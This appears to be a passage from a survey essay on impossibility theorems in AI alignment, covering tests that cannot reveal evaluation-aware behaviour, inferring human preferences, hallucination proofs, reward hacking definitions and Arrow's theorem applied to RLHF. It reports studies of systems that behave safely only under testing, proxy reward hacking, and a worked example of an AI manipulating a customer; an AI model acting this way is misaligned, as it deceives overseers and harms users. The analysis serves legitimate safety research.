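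This bound is more useful to a developer than the theorem because it gives testers the task of making tests look like real use. But the standard is demanding. To guarantee that the probability of a harmful action is at most one in a million higher in real use than in tests, the formula requires Z to reveal no more than 5 × 10⁻¹³ bits.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always had guardrails in tests, but only half the time in real use. One agent always took the safe path, and the other took a dangerous shortcut when the guardrails were missing. Over 100,000 runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the tests and the second failed 0.008%. In real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second failed 48.4%. Testing the agents without guardrails would have exposed the difference at once.

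In a second experiment, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to print "REFUSE" when its instructions announced a test and "COMPLY" when they announced ordinary use. It did so perfectly on new questions. But when the announcements were paraphrased, it printed the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It printed neither label in two thirds of the cases, and 959 of the 960 labels it did print were "REFUSE". The model had apparently learned to react to particular wording and not to the idea of a test. Santos-Grueiro takes the result as further evidence that tests reveal little, but a tester who had varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

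The experiment does show that a system of the worrying kind can exist, and that about 1,500 training examples were enough to make one. But it is no evidence about whether ordinary training would produce a special rule for tests by accident, because the training examples taught the rule directly. It therefore doesn't answer the objection that training favours simple behaviour and so would avoid such a rule, although Santos-Grueiro uses it that way.

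### What looking inside would change

Santos-Grueiro recommends recording a system's internal activity as well as its answers. A tester can then distinguish two systems that give identical answers if their patterns of internal activity have different distributions in some tested conversations. The theorem then no longer applies, because the tester observes more than behaviour.

But a difference in internal activity shows only that the systems differ. Two harmless models that started training from different random numbers would also differ internally. To use the recording, a tester must know which patterns indicate a hidden rule, and Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that current tools don't robustly guarantee this.

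A tester who has access to the weights, rather than only recordings, can search for inputs that would trigger a rule or try to prove that no input does. The rule in the lava example is easy to find by reading the agent's code, which compares the density of guardrails with 0.9. A rule spread over billions of weights would be much harder to find, and someone trying to hide it could make it harder still.

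### Three strange explanations of one person

If people knew what an AI system would do in every situation, they could judge whether it was safe without asking what it values. But an AI that has to act on a person's behalf needs to know what that person wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not reveal this.

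Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. A reward function R scores how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

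Suppose Leo eats crisps every evening and says he wants to lose weight. Most people would conclude that he wants to be healthier but lacks willpower. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs that fit any policy, which they call degenerate:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Leo wants nothing | p_π produces π whatever the reward is | 0 for every action |
| Leo wants to do exactly what he does | p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π gives 1 to the action Leo takes and 0 to all others |
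| Leo wants to avoid exactly what he does | −p_g picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π gives −1 to the action Leo takes and 0 to all others |

The first pair fits because p_π ignores the reward and produces Leo's behaviour directly. In the second, only π(s), the action Leo takes, scores 1 in situation s, so the planner picks it. The third reverses both the reward and the planner, and the reversals cancel out.

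The trick in the first row works with any reward function. Leo might want most of all to be King of Sweden, but have a planner that ignores this and has him eat crisps. His behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. This is a "no free lunch" result, like the theorems of that name about learning algorithms.

An AI that relied only on Leo's behaviour could therefore serve him very badly. Its regret is the difference between the most reward it could have obtained for him and what it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. For example, suppose it must press one of two buttons, and one is worth 1 to Leo and the other −1. If it presses the wrong one, its regret is 2. If it doesn't know which is which,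 the best it can do is flip a coin, which has an expected regret of 1.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often face a similar problem and usually resolve it by preferring simple explanations. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with anything, but 10 is the simplest guess. One might hope that "Leo lacks willpower" is likewise simpler than the degenerate explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Write K for the length of the shortest program that produces something, and c for a small number of bits. Any pair (p, R) that fits Leo can be turned into his policy by applying p to R, which takes only a short extra instruction. And his policy can be turned into a degenerate pair with another short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and do this". So

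K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c and K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c.

Together these give K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + 2c. No explanation that fits Leo can be much simpler than the one in which he wants nothing, or than either of the other two degenerate pairs. Reversing both parts of any explanation also takes only a short instruction, so "Leo wants to be healthy and is fairly good at it" is about as simple as "Leo wants to be ill and is fairly bad at it".

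Two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still get very different weights. The usual way to favour simple explanations halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of description, so a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. The theorem allows small differences like this, which depend on the programming language, but it gives no reason to expect them to favour the right explanation.

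Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they argue for this without proving it. They point out that a sensible explanation has to include precise facts about bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the explanation would have to cover why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. An account of Leo's mistakes therefore contains information about whoever is judging him, which isn't in his behaviour. If the conjecture is false, simplicity still doesn't identify Leo's values, but it no longer counts heavily against the sensible explanation.

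Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward is as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but one could still divide the complexity as required by using the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

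The argument may seem to prove too much, but it isn't invalid just because something similar applies to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with a starting state. By the same reasoning, a "law" that ignores the starting state and produces everything that ever happens would be about as simple as the real laws and starting state together. Simplicity can help to find a good prediction of what Leo will do, but it doesn't determine which part of the prediction to call his values. There may be no part of Leo's brain that corresponds to a reward function. The choice still has consequences, because an AI that acts on his behalf has to treat something as his values.

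An advertisement that increases sales may have informed customers or manipulated them, and the sales figures fit both explanations. Suppose a customer can get 10 points of satisfaction if an AI leaves her alone. The AI could instead manipulate her into craving something very easy to supply. Satisfying that craving is worth 1,000 points if it reflects what she really wants, and 5 if it doesn't. Even if the AI thinks there is only a 1% chance that the craving is genuine, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or about 15 points. This is more than the 10 from leaving her alone, so the AI would manipulate her.

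### What people assume about each other

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. Their result rules out an AI that learns what people want without any such assumptions, but not one that has some built in.

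A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they make mistakes but choose better options more often. This rules out the explanation that Leo always does the opposite of what he wants. But it makes systematic mistakes look like preferences. If Leo eats crisps every night, an AI that treats mistakes as random will conclude that he values crisps more than his health.

Asking Leo what he wants adds nothing to what Armstrong and Mindermann suppose the observer knows, because the policy π already includes everything he would say in reply to any question. His answers help only if the observer also assumes that they are evidence of what he wants. That is a reasonable assumption, but people sometimes lie or misunderstand themselves, so the AI also needs some idea of when to trust him.

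Looking inside the person could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action.

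If Alice were a program, her code might reveal whether she wants to win or lose. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A brain has no labelled variables, and in an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes suggested that even a perfect model of a brain might not help without a rule for reading beliefs and preferences from it.

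Such a rule would have to include assumptions about what counts as a preference. People could test some of these assumptions, for example by checking whether the part of the brain that supposedly represents Alice's chance of winning changes when she sees Bob's cards. That would help establish what she believes, but someone would still have to decide whether an urge to flatter Bob, which she might regret the next morning, counts as something she values.

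## How much depends on how strictly safety is defined?

After people decide what a system should value, they still have to decide how closely it must match those values. Safety is often easier to prove impossible if the definition allows no mistakes than if it allows a few, but fewer people need safety that strict. Some well-known impossibility results about AI no longer apply once the definition allows a small amount of error.

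### A question a system can't answer about itself

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider systems that may either answer a question or reply "don't know". They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. If it uses randomness, every answer it has any chance of giving must be right.
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
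- A system is a human-level reasoner if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a case, the system has some chance above zero of solving that case too.

Their theorem is that a system that is accurate and trusted can't be a human-level reasoner. The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs always stop. Suppose A always replies in finite time and always gives the same reply to the same question. Now write a program G that works as follows:

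1. G asks A whether G always stops.
2. If A answers "yes", G runs forever.
3. If A gives any other reply, G stops at once.

A would be wrong to answer "yes". It would also be wrong to answer "no", because G would then stop. So an accurate A must answer "don't know", in which case G also stops.

Someone who assumes that A is accurate can infer that it won't answer "yes" and conclude that G stops, which solves a case that A can't. Pérez-Acle's safe program that no rulebook can certify has the same structure.

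Her only advantage is that G isn't about her own answers. Suppose Anna never gives a wrong answer, and somebody asks her, "Will you answer no to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so she has to stay silent. A friend who trusts her can correctly say that she won't answer no, without being cleverer than she is. Similarly, a second AI system that trusted A could solve G as easily as a person could.

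Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. They distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's claim that Gödel's theorem shows human minds can do things no machine can.

In the simple version, nobody needs to trust A. A person can ask A the question once and learn from the reply what G will do. If the reply is "yes", G runs forever and A is wrong. If it is anything else, G stops and A has failed to say so. So under this definition, no system that always replies, and always gives the same reply to the same question, can be a human-level reasoner, even if it is inaccurate and nobody trusts it.

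Trust matters in the full proof, which also covers systems that flip coins or sometimes never reply. In that proof, G receives a program P and a record of A judging P. If the record is genuine and ends with A approving P, G runs P on the same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise G stops. If A could approve G, there would be a genuine record of A doing so. If G finished when given its own text and that record, its output would have to equal that same output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. So G would never finish, and A would have approved a program that doesn't always stop.

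A person can know that this G stops on every input only if she knows that the programs A approves stop. She can't check that with any finite number of runs, so she has to assume it. Panigrahy and Sharan allow her trust to come from a proof, from tests or from both. If it comes from tests, her proof that G stops is no more certain than those tests.

### "Safe" or "accurate"?

Panigrahy and Sharan concluded in a September 2025 preprint that "safety, trust and AGI are mutually incompatible". The version for FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing, has the same core argument, but its conclusion is about accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning.

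| 2025 wording | 2026 wording | What the proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Accurate | The system never gives a wrong answer, but may decline |
| Trusted | Trusted | Some people assume that it never gives a wrong answer |
| AGI | Human-level reasoning | It has some chance of solving every case that a person can provably solve |

The theorem shows that if people correctly assume a system never misjudges whether a program stops, there is a program that they can approve but the system can't. The 2025 wording makes this sound like a proof that any AGI people rely on must be dangerous, which would be a much stronger result. The system harms nobody by declining to judge that program, and people often want a safe system to decline when it is unsure.

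As a definition of safety, the 2025 wording has the same problem as defining alignment as never making a false claim. A system could be "safe" even if it correctly tells anyone who asks how to make a nerve agent, but a harmless mistake about a sorting program makes it "unsafe".

The 2026 wording is an improvement, but "human-level reasoning" still implies more than the definition requires. A system that answers by tossing a coin meets the definition, because it has an even chance of solving any yes-or-no case, though few people would call it an AGI. A mathematician who answers only when she has a proof doesn't meet it, because other people can prove things that she can't. The coin-tossing system doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is inaccurate.

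The 2026 version also includes a result about harm. Suppose A always replies and does nothing harmful while working out its reply. A program asks A whether the program is harmless, does something harmful if A answers "yes", and otherwise does nothing. An accurate A can't approve this program, so the program is harmless. Harmlessness is closer to what people usually mean by safety, but A's only failure here is not approving a harmless program, which a cautious developer could accept.

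### What if the system may sometimes be wrong?

Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a looser requirement, which they call calibration. The program A is asked about may behave randomly. If A answers "stops" with probability p, and p is above zero, the program's chance of stopping must lie between p − 0.25 and p + 0.25. The same rule applies to the answer "doesn't stop".

To defeat a calibrated A that always replies, they construct a program that asks A about itself over and over, until it is nearly sure whether p is above or below one half. If p seems to be above one half, the program runs forever, and if p seems to be below, it stops. Every value of p above zero then breaks the rule:

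| Chance that A answers "stops" | Chance that the program stops | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 | At most 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1, because it usually keeps asking forever | At least 0.25 |
| Above 0 but less than 0.5 | At least 0.99 | Less than 0.75 |

So p must be zero. A never answers "stops", although the program then stops at least 99% of the time.

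Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always reply "don't know". This doesn't quite follow, because the rule allows A to answer "doesn't stop" up to a quarter of the time about a program that almost always stops. But that answer doesn't solve the case either.

The theorem therefore still holds with this kind of tolerance, but most people would ask for a different kind. A weather forecaster is calibrated in the usual sense if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain, even if she is badly wrong about a particular day. Panigrahy and Sharan apply their tolerance to each program separately, so A can't be badly wrong about any program.

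Relaxing the definition of human-level reasoning removes the problem. A system that never gives a wrong answer could still solve 99.99% of the cases people bring to it. If it declined to judge G, it would leave one case unsolved. The theorem shows that each system has some cases like G, but not that anyone is likely to need them solved.

The paper acknowledges most of this. It calls the result worst-case, says that a system limited by it could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances", and accepts that looser definitions might be achievable and useful. It also notes that training a new version of A to solve G doesn't get around the theorem, because the new version has its own G. More speculatively, it suggests that programs that call the system judging them may not be far-fetched once systems are general-purpose. Programs that call an AI model are common, but G also has to do the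 opposite of what the model predicts, which is much rarer.

The result also holds under a time limit of T steps. Like Pérez-Acle's always-right checker, an accurate system needs nearly T steps to judge some programs, although someone who trusts the system can settle the same cases in a few lines. Panigrahy and Sharan translate this into the problem of finding a route on a map that has about T places and is described by a short program. The system needs almost as many steps as there are places to determine that no route exists.

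### Do language models have to make things up?

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were true. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that nobody can eliminate hallucination. Their definition, unlike Panigrahy and Sharan's, doesn't include the option of declining to answer.

They represent the truth by a computable function f, which gives the only correct output f(s) for each input s. A model hallucinates if, however long its training lasts, there is some input on which its output differs from f(s). The proof uses a method called diagonalisation. List all the models in some class, including every stage of their training, and list all possible questions. Then choose f so that it disagrees with the first model on the first question, with the second model on the second question, and so on. Three models and three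 questions are enough to show the pattern:

| | What is the capital of France? | What is 2 + 2? | What colour is grass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Paris** | 4 | Green |
| Model 2 | Paris | **4** | Green |
| Model 3 | Paris | 4 | **Green** |
| f | Lyon | 5 | Red |

Every model now differs from f on at least one question. A stronger version makes f differ from the first model on every question, from the second model on every question after the first, and so on. Each model is then wrong on all but finitely many questions.

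As the table also shows, the proof oddly defines the "truth" as whatever the models don't answer. For any class of models that a program can list, there is some possible world in which they all hallucinate, but the theorem doesn't show that ours is such a world. Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable in reality because their formal world is part of the real one. That would follow only if the real truth were one of the functions on which the models hallucinate.

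A more realistic example is the task of listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ when n is 100, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially with n can't print them all when n is large. But a sensible model would reply that the list is too long to print, and this counts as a hallucination only because the term is defined to allow one correct output per question.

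Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but this doesn't fit their own definition, under which "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever f(s) is something else. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. The same is true of people, since anyone who answers a question without having seen the answer could be wrong in some possible world.

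Their theorem about all computable models also assumes that a model learns about f only from examples of questions and answers. They say it doesn't apply to models that consult search engines, databases or calculators, as many chatbots do. They argue that nobody can use language models automatically for safety-critical decisions without such aids or human control, and they call this a "direct corollary" of their results. It isn't a corollary, because a proof that a model makes some mistakes in some possible world doesn't show how often it misreads X-rays in practice.

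### How infinitely many mistakes can be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility result and prove a slightly stronger version, in which there is a single truth for which every computable model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. But they also prove that some training method, given enough correct training data, can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the truth is.

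Both theorems can be true because an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and gets all the others wrong makes infinitely many mistakes. But the chance that it gets the next question wrong is 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. More training can push the mistakes further down the list without ever eliminating them.

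The training method in the proof makes the model memorise every question and answer in its training data. The model repeats the stored answer when it sees a question again, and otherwise prints nothing. Very long questions are rare, so there is some length that almost no question exceeds. With enough data, the training data will contain nearly every question up to that length that people are at all likely to ask.

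The amount of data needed can be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion possible strings of ten characters, and each extra character multiplies the number by 27. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this exponential growth without assuming more about language or the truth. No method can guarantee in advance that a given amount of data will be enough, either, unless its users know something about how long questions tend to be.

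They show that diagonalisation doesn't explain the mistakes that real models make, which must come from the data or the algorithm. They don't suggest that anyone should train a model this way. Their title is still more hopeful than a developer should be, because the proof assumes that every training answer is correct and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. An attacker who searches for questions that the model gets wrong changes that mix, so a mistake that ordinary users would almost never meet may turn up every day.

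The impossibility theorem also depends on counting "I don't know" as a mistake. If declining were always acceptable, the theorem would have to require useful answers too, as Panigrahy and Sharan do.

### When can a proxy be trusted completely?

Developers often train systems with a proxy, a reward function that stands in for what they really want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when raising a system's proxy reward can never lower its true reward.

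Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy then prefers π, although π′ is really better. If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot follows a fixed plan for which rooms to clean. The proxy and the owner's true reward are then an unhackable pair, because a plan that scores higher than another on the proxy never cleans fewer rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the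 owner prefers the two clean rooms.

A pair of reward functions is always unhackable if one of them gives every policy the same score, or if both rank all the policies in the same order. In either case, no change of policy can raise the score on one while lowering it on the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable pairs if the set of policies contains every stochastic policy, meaning every policy that may choose its actions at random.

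A delivery robot with a single decision shows why randomness matters. It can leave a parcel in the street, leave it with a neighbour or hand it to the customer. The true rewards for these options are 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3.

| What the robot does | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always leaves the parcel in the street | 0 | 0 |
| Always leaves it with a neighbour | 1 | 1 |
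| Always hands it to the customer | 2 | 3 |
| Hands it over with probability 0.45, otherwise leaves it in the street | 0.9 | 1.35 |

The proxy and true rewards rank the three fixed choices in the same order. But the random policy scores higher than the neighbour under the proxy (1.35 to 1) and lower under the true reward (0.9 to 1). This reversal occurs whenever the probability of handing the parcel over is between one third and one half.

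We can see why this is so hard to avoid by drawing each policy for the delivery robot as a point in a triangle whose corners are the three fixed choices. Policies with the same true reward lie on a straight line, and the lines for different rewards are parallel. The proxy has its own set of parallel lines. If the two sets run in different directions, they cross, and near any crossing some changes of policy raise the proxy reward but lower the true one. To avoid this, the lines must run in the same direction, with both rewards increasing the same way. The proxy then ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, as it would if it gave 0, 10 and 20. In tasks with many steps, the average reward is also linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation.

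Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help. Suppose one robot hands over 94% of parcels and leaves the rest in the street, while another hands over 90% and leaves the rest with a neighbour. The first robot scores higher on the proxy (2.82 against 2.80) but lower on the true reward (1.88 against 1.90).

With a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist. For the three fixed deliveries, a proxy that gives 0, 1 and 1 doesn't distinguish the neighbour from the customer, but it never scores the worse of two choices higher. Real neural networks store their weights in a limited number of bits, so strictly speaking they can follow only finitely many policies. The finite result therefore applies to them, but it offers little reassurance because those policies include ones very close to the 45% mixture. It guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but a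 developer may not have found it.

### How large a loss should count?

The definition by Skalse and colleagues sets no minimum loss, so a proxy is hackable even if the worst mistake it could cause is a loss of one millionth. In the delivery example, the loss from misranking two policies is always less than one third, and a robot that earns the highest possible proxy reward hands over every parcel, which is also what the customer wants.

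Allowing small losses removes the impossibility. Suppose the proxy reward of every policy is within ε of its true reward. If the proxy prefers π to π′, then

J₁(π′) − J₁(π) ≤ (J₂(π′) + ε) − (J₂(π) − ε) < 2ε.

The loss from trusting the proxy is therefore always less than 2ε. The difficult part is making the proxy that accurate for every policy, including strange ones that nobody has tried.

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative and call for work on proxies that are safe approximately, with high probability or under limited optimisation. They chose a strict definition because researchers can't reliably predict which policies training will pass through. This concern has some empirical support. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues built proxies for nine settings and that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the true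 reward rose along with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before further training, and require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition as

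J₁(π*) < J₁(π_ref),

where π* is the best policy according to the proxy and π_ref is the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy for the delivery robot chooses each of the three options a third of the time. It earns a true reward of 1, and the correlation between the true and proxy rewards is about 0.98. The policy that maximizes the proxy earns a true reward of 2, which is more than the reference policy earns, so there is no hacking.

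A fourth option could let the robot forge the customer's signature and throw the parcel away, for a true reward of −10 but a proxy reward of 10. If the reference policy does this once in 10,000 deliveries and otherwise behaves as before, the correlation is still about 0.96. But a robot that maximises the proxy will forge every signature, which is far worse than the reference policy. This is still unsafe under the looser definition, even though the small misranking in the original example is not.

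The definition of hacking sets no minimum size for the loss, so doing even slightly worse than the reference policy counts. Missing out on a huge improvement over the reference policy is not hacking, which makes the test easy to pass when that policy is poor.

Avoiding hacking is possible under this looser definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its method of correcting a proxy does so under the paper's assumptions. But the definition covers only the policy that scores best on the proxy, and training may stop before reaching it. A delivery robot that used to leave every parcel with a neighbour might end up handing 45% to their recipients and dropping the rest in the street. Its proxy reward would have risen while its service got worse, which only the stricter definition counts as hacking.

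## What do theorems built on axioms about preference rule out?

Some impossibility theorems don't depend on any single strict requirement. They start from several axioms, or basic requirements, that each look mild, and prove that nothing can meet them all. For four axioms, the conclusion is

¬(A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₄).

Like the no-go theorems in physics, these theorems prove that a set of axioms can't all hold together, but they don't show which axiom to give up. One family concerns systems that serve many people with different values, and another concerns systems that should let people switch them off.

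### Three people and a cycle

Suppose Priya, Tom and Mei share an AI assistant and must decide how it responds to medical questions.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Direct answer | Cautious answer | Refusal |
| Tom | Cautious answer | Refusal | Direct answer |
| Mei | Refusal | Direct answer | Cautious answer |

Two of the three people prefer direct answers to cautious ones, two prefer cautious answers to refusals, and two prefer refusals to direct answers. The majority preferences therefore form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

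Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that other voting rules have faults too. His theorem covers rules that combine the rankings of finitely many people into one collective ranking. With three or more options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Ordering.** The collective ranking compares every pair of options and contains no cycles.
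- **Pareto.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator.** There is no person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.

The proof is short for three people if the rule also treats all people alike and all options alike. Independence then implies that every two-to-one split has the same result. If the majority wins, we get the cycle above, and if the minority wins, we get its reverse. The remaining possibility is a tie. Suppose Priya and Tom both rank direct first, cautious second and refusal third, while Mei ranks refusal first, direct second and cautious third. Refusal then ties with both other options, so those two must tie with each other. But all three people prefer direct to cautious, which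 contradicts Pareto. Arrow's full proof replaces equal treatment with the much weaker condition that nobody is a dictator.

A rule that gives up one condition can meet the others. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. It always produces a ranking but breaks independence. In the example, every option gets three points. If Tom swaps his second and third choices, direct answers get four points and cautious ones still get three, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

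Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent an assistant from being aligned with Priya alone, because the assistant can copy her ranking. This makes her a dictator in Arrow's sense, but only over her own assistant. The theorem can still apply if she ranks flats separately by rent, size and commute and wants a rule to combine the three rankings, because the proof doesn't require the rankings to come from different people.

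Nothing in the theorem is specific to AI either. It applies equally to parliaments and to friends choosing a film.

### Does the theorem rule out learning from human feedback?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for the kind of answer they preferred. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to this method and concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI democratically. But the theorem isn't about uniqueness. Many rules meet all but one of its conditions, and people can choose among them. The paper's list of axioms also omits unrestricted domain, one of the easier conditions to give up.

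Mishra also uses a theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and give each of at least two people the final say over a pair of options. In Mishra's example, two raters rank three statements about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, (3) it is too complicated to say. One rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that giving each rater the final say over one pair puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this leads to an inconsistency.

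These rankings don't create a conflict, because statement 2 can win: neither of the other statements is preferred to it by both raters. A conflict does arise if, from best to worst, the first rater ranks the statements 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 1, 2, 3. Suppose the first rater has the final say between 1 and 3, which rules out 1, and the second has the final say between 2 and 3, which rules out 3. Pareto then rules out 2, because both raters prefer 1 to it, so no statement can be chosen.

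Sen's theorem is sound, but it shows only that some combinations of preferences conflict. It doesn't support Mishra's claim that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Mishra's advice that developers publish their voting rules is more useful, because training applies such a rule even if nobody chose it.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what that rule usually is. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), to the raters' comparisons. The standard Bradley–Terry formula for the chance that a rater prefers y to y′ is

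1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

If y scores one point more than y′, the chance that y is preferred is about 73%. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the fitted model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. Developers who use this method have therefore already given up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

This matters because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Suppose we add a paraphrase of the direct answer to the example, and everyone ranks it just below the original. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, refusals now get five points and cautious answers get four. The two were tied before, and nobody has changed their mind about either. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide which answers count as close.

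Real reward models can't give every answer its own score, because they have to judge answers that no rater has seen. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models that add up an answer's features using fixed weights. They prove that a broad class of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry, then sometimes breaks even Pareto. Suppose four raters compare these answers:

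| Answer | Humour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 |

Three raters give humour a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2. The fourth gives humour a weight of −1 and accuracy 0.5. All four prefer D to C. But fitting the formula to all their comparisons gives weights of about 0.55 for humour and 0.30 for accuracy, which rank C above D. The comparison of C with D hardly affects the fit, because the large differences between A, B and the other two answers dominate it.

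The mistake here is tiny because C and D are almost the same, and the theorem sets no minimum size for it. Weights of 1 and 2 would avoid it and respect the unanimous preference and every majority preference. Ge and colleagues give a rule that always respects unanimous preferences, and that follows the majority whenever its preferences form a ranking the model can express. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates these two axioms less often than the standard method, including on real data. So the theorem rules out a common way of fitting reward models, but not reward models that meet both axioms.

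### Other ways out of Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem covers rules that receive only rankings. If people also report how strongly they feel, a rule can add up their scores. Suppose Priya scores a direct answer, a cautious answer and a refusal at 10, 9 and 0, Tom scores them at 0, 10 and 5, and Mei scores them at 9, 8 and 10. The totals are 19, 27 and 15, so the cautious answer wins and there is no cycle. But adding the scores requires someone to decide that Priya's 10 means as much as Tom's.

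Halpern and colleagues explain that the usual training data, with one comparison from each rater, can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater can be enough to recover the mix of preferences.

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to limit the kinds of disagreement allowed. The three responses can be ordered from refusal through caution to directness. Tom and Priya each like a response less the further it is from their favourite, but Mei likes both extremes better than the middle. If everyone's preferences followed the same pattern as Tom's and Priya's, and the number of people were odd, majority voting would never produce a cycle. Preferences about how cautious an assistant should be may follow this pattern, but disagreements about religion or politics often can't be placed on a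 single scale.

The assistant could also choose at random, giving each response a third of the time. This mixture wins against any alternative as often as it loses. A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains models towards such mixtures. Random choice seems reasonable for the style of a poem, but patients might object if chance decided whether they got medical advice.

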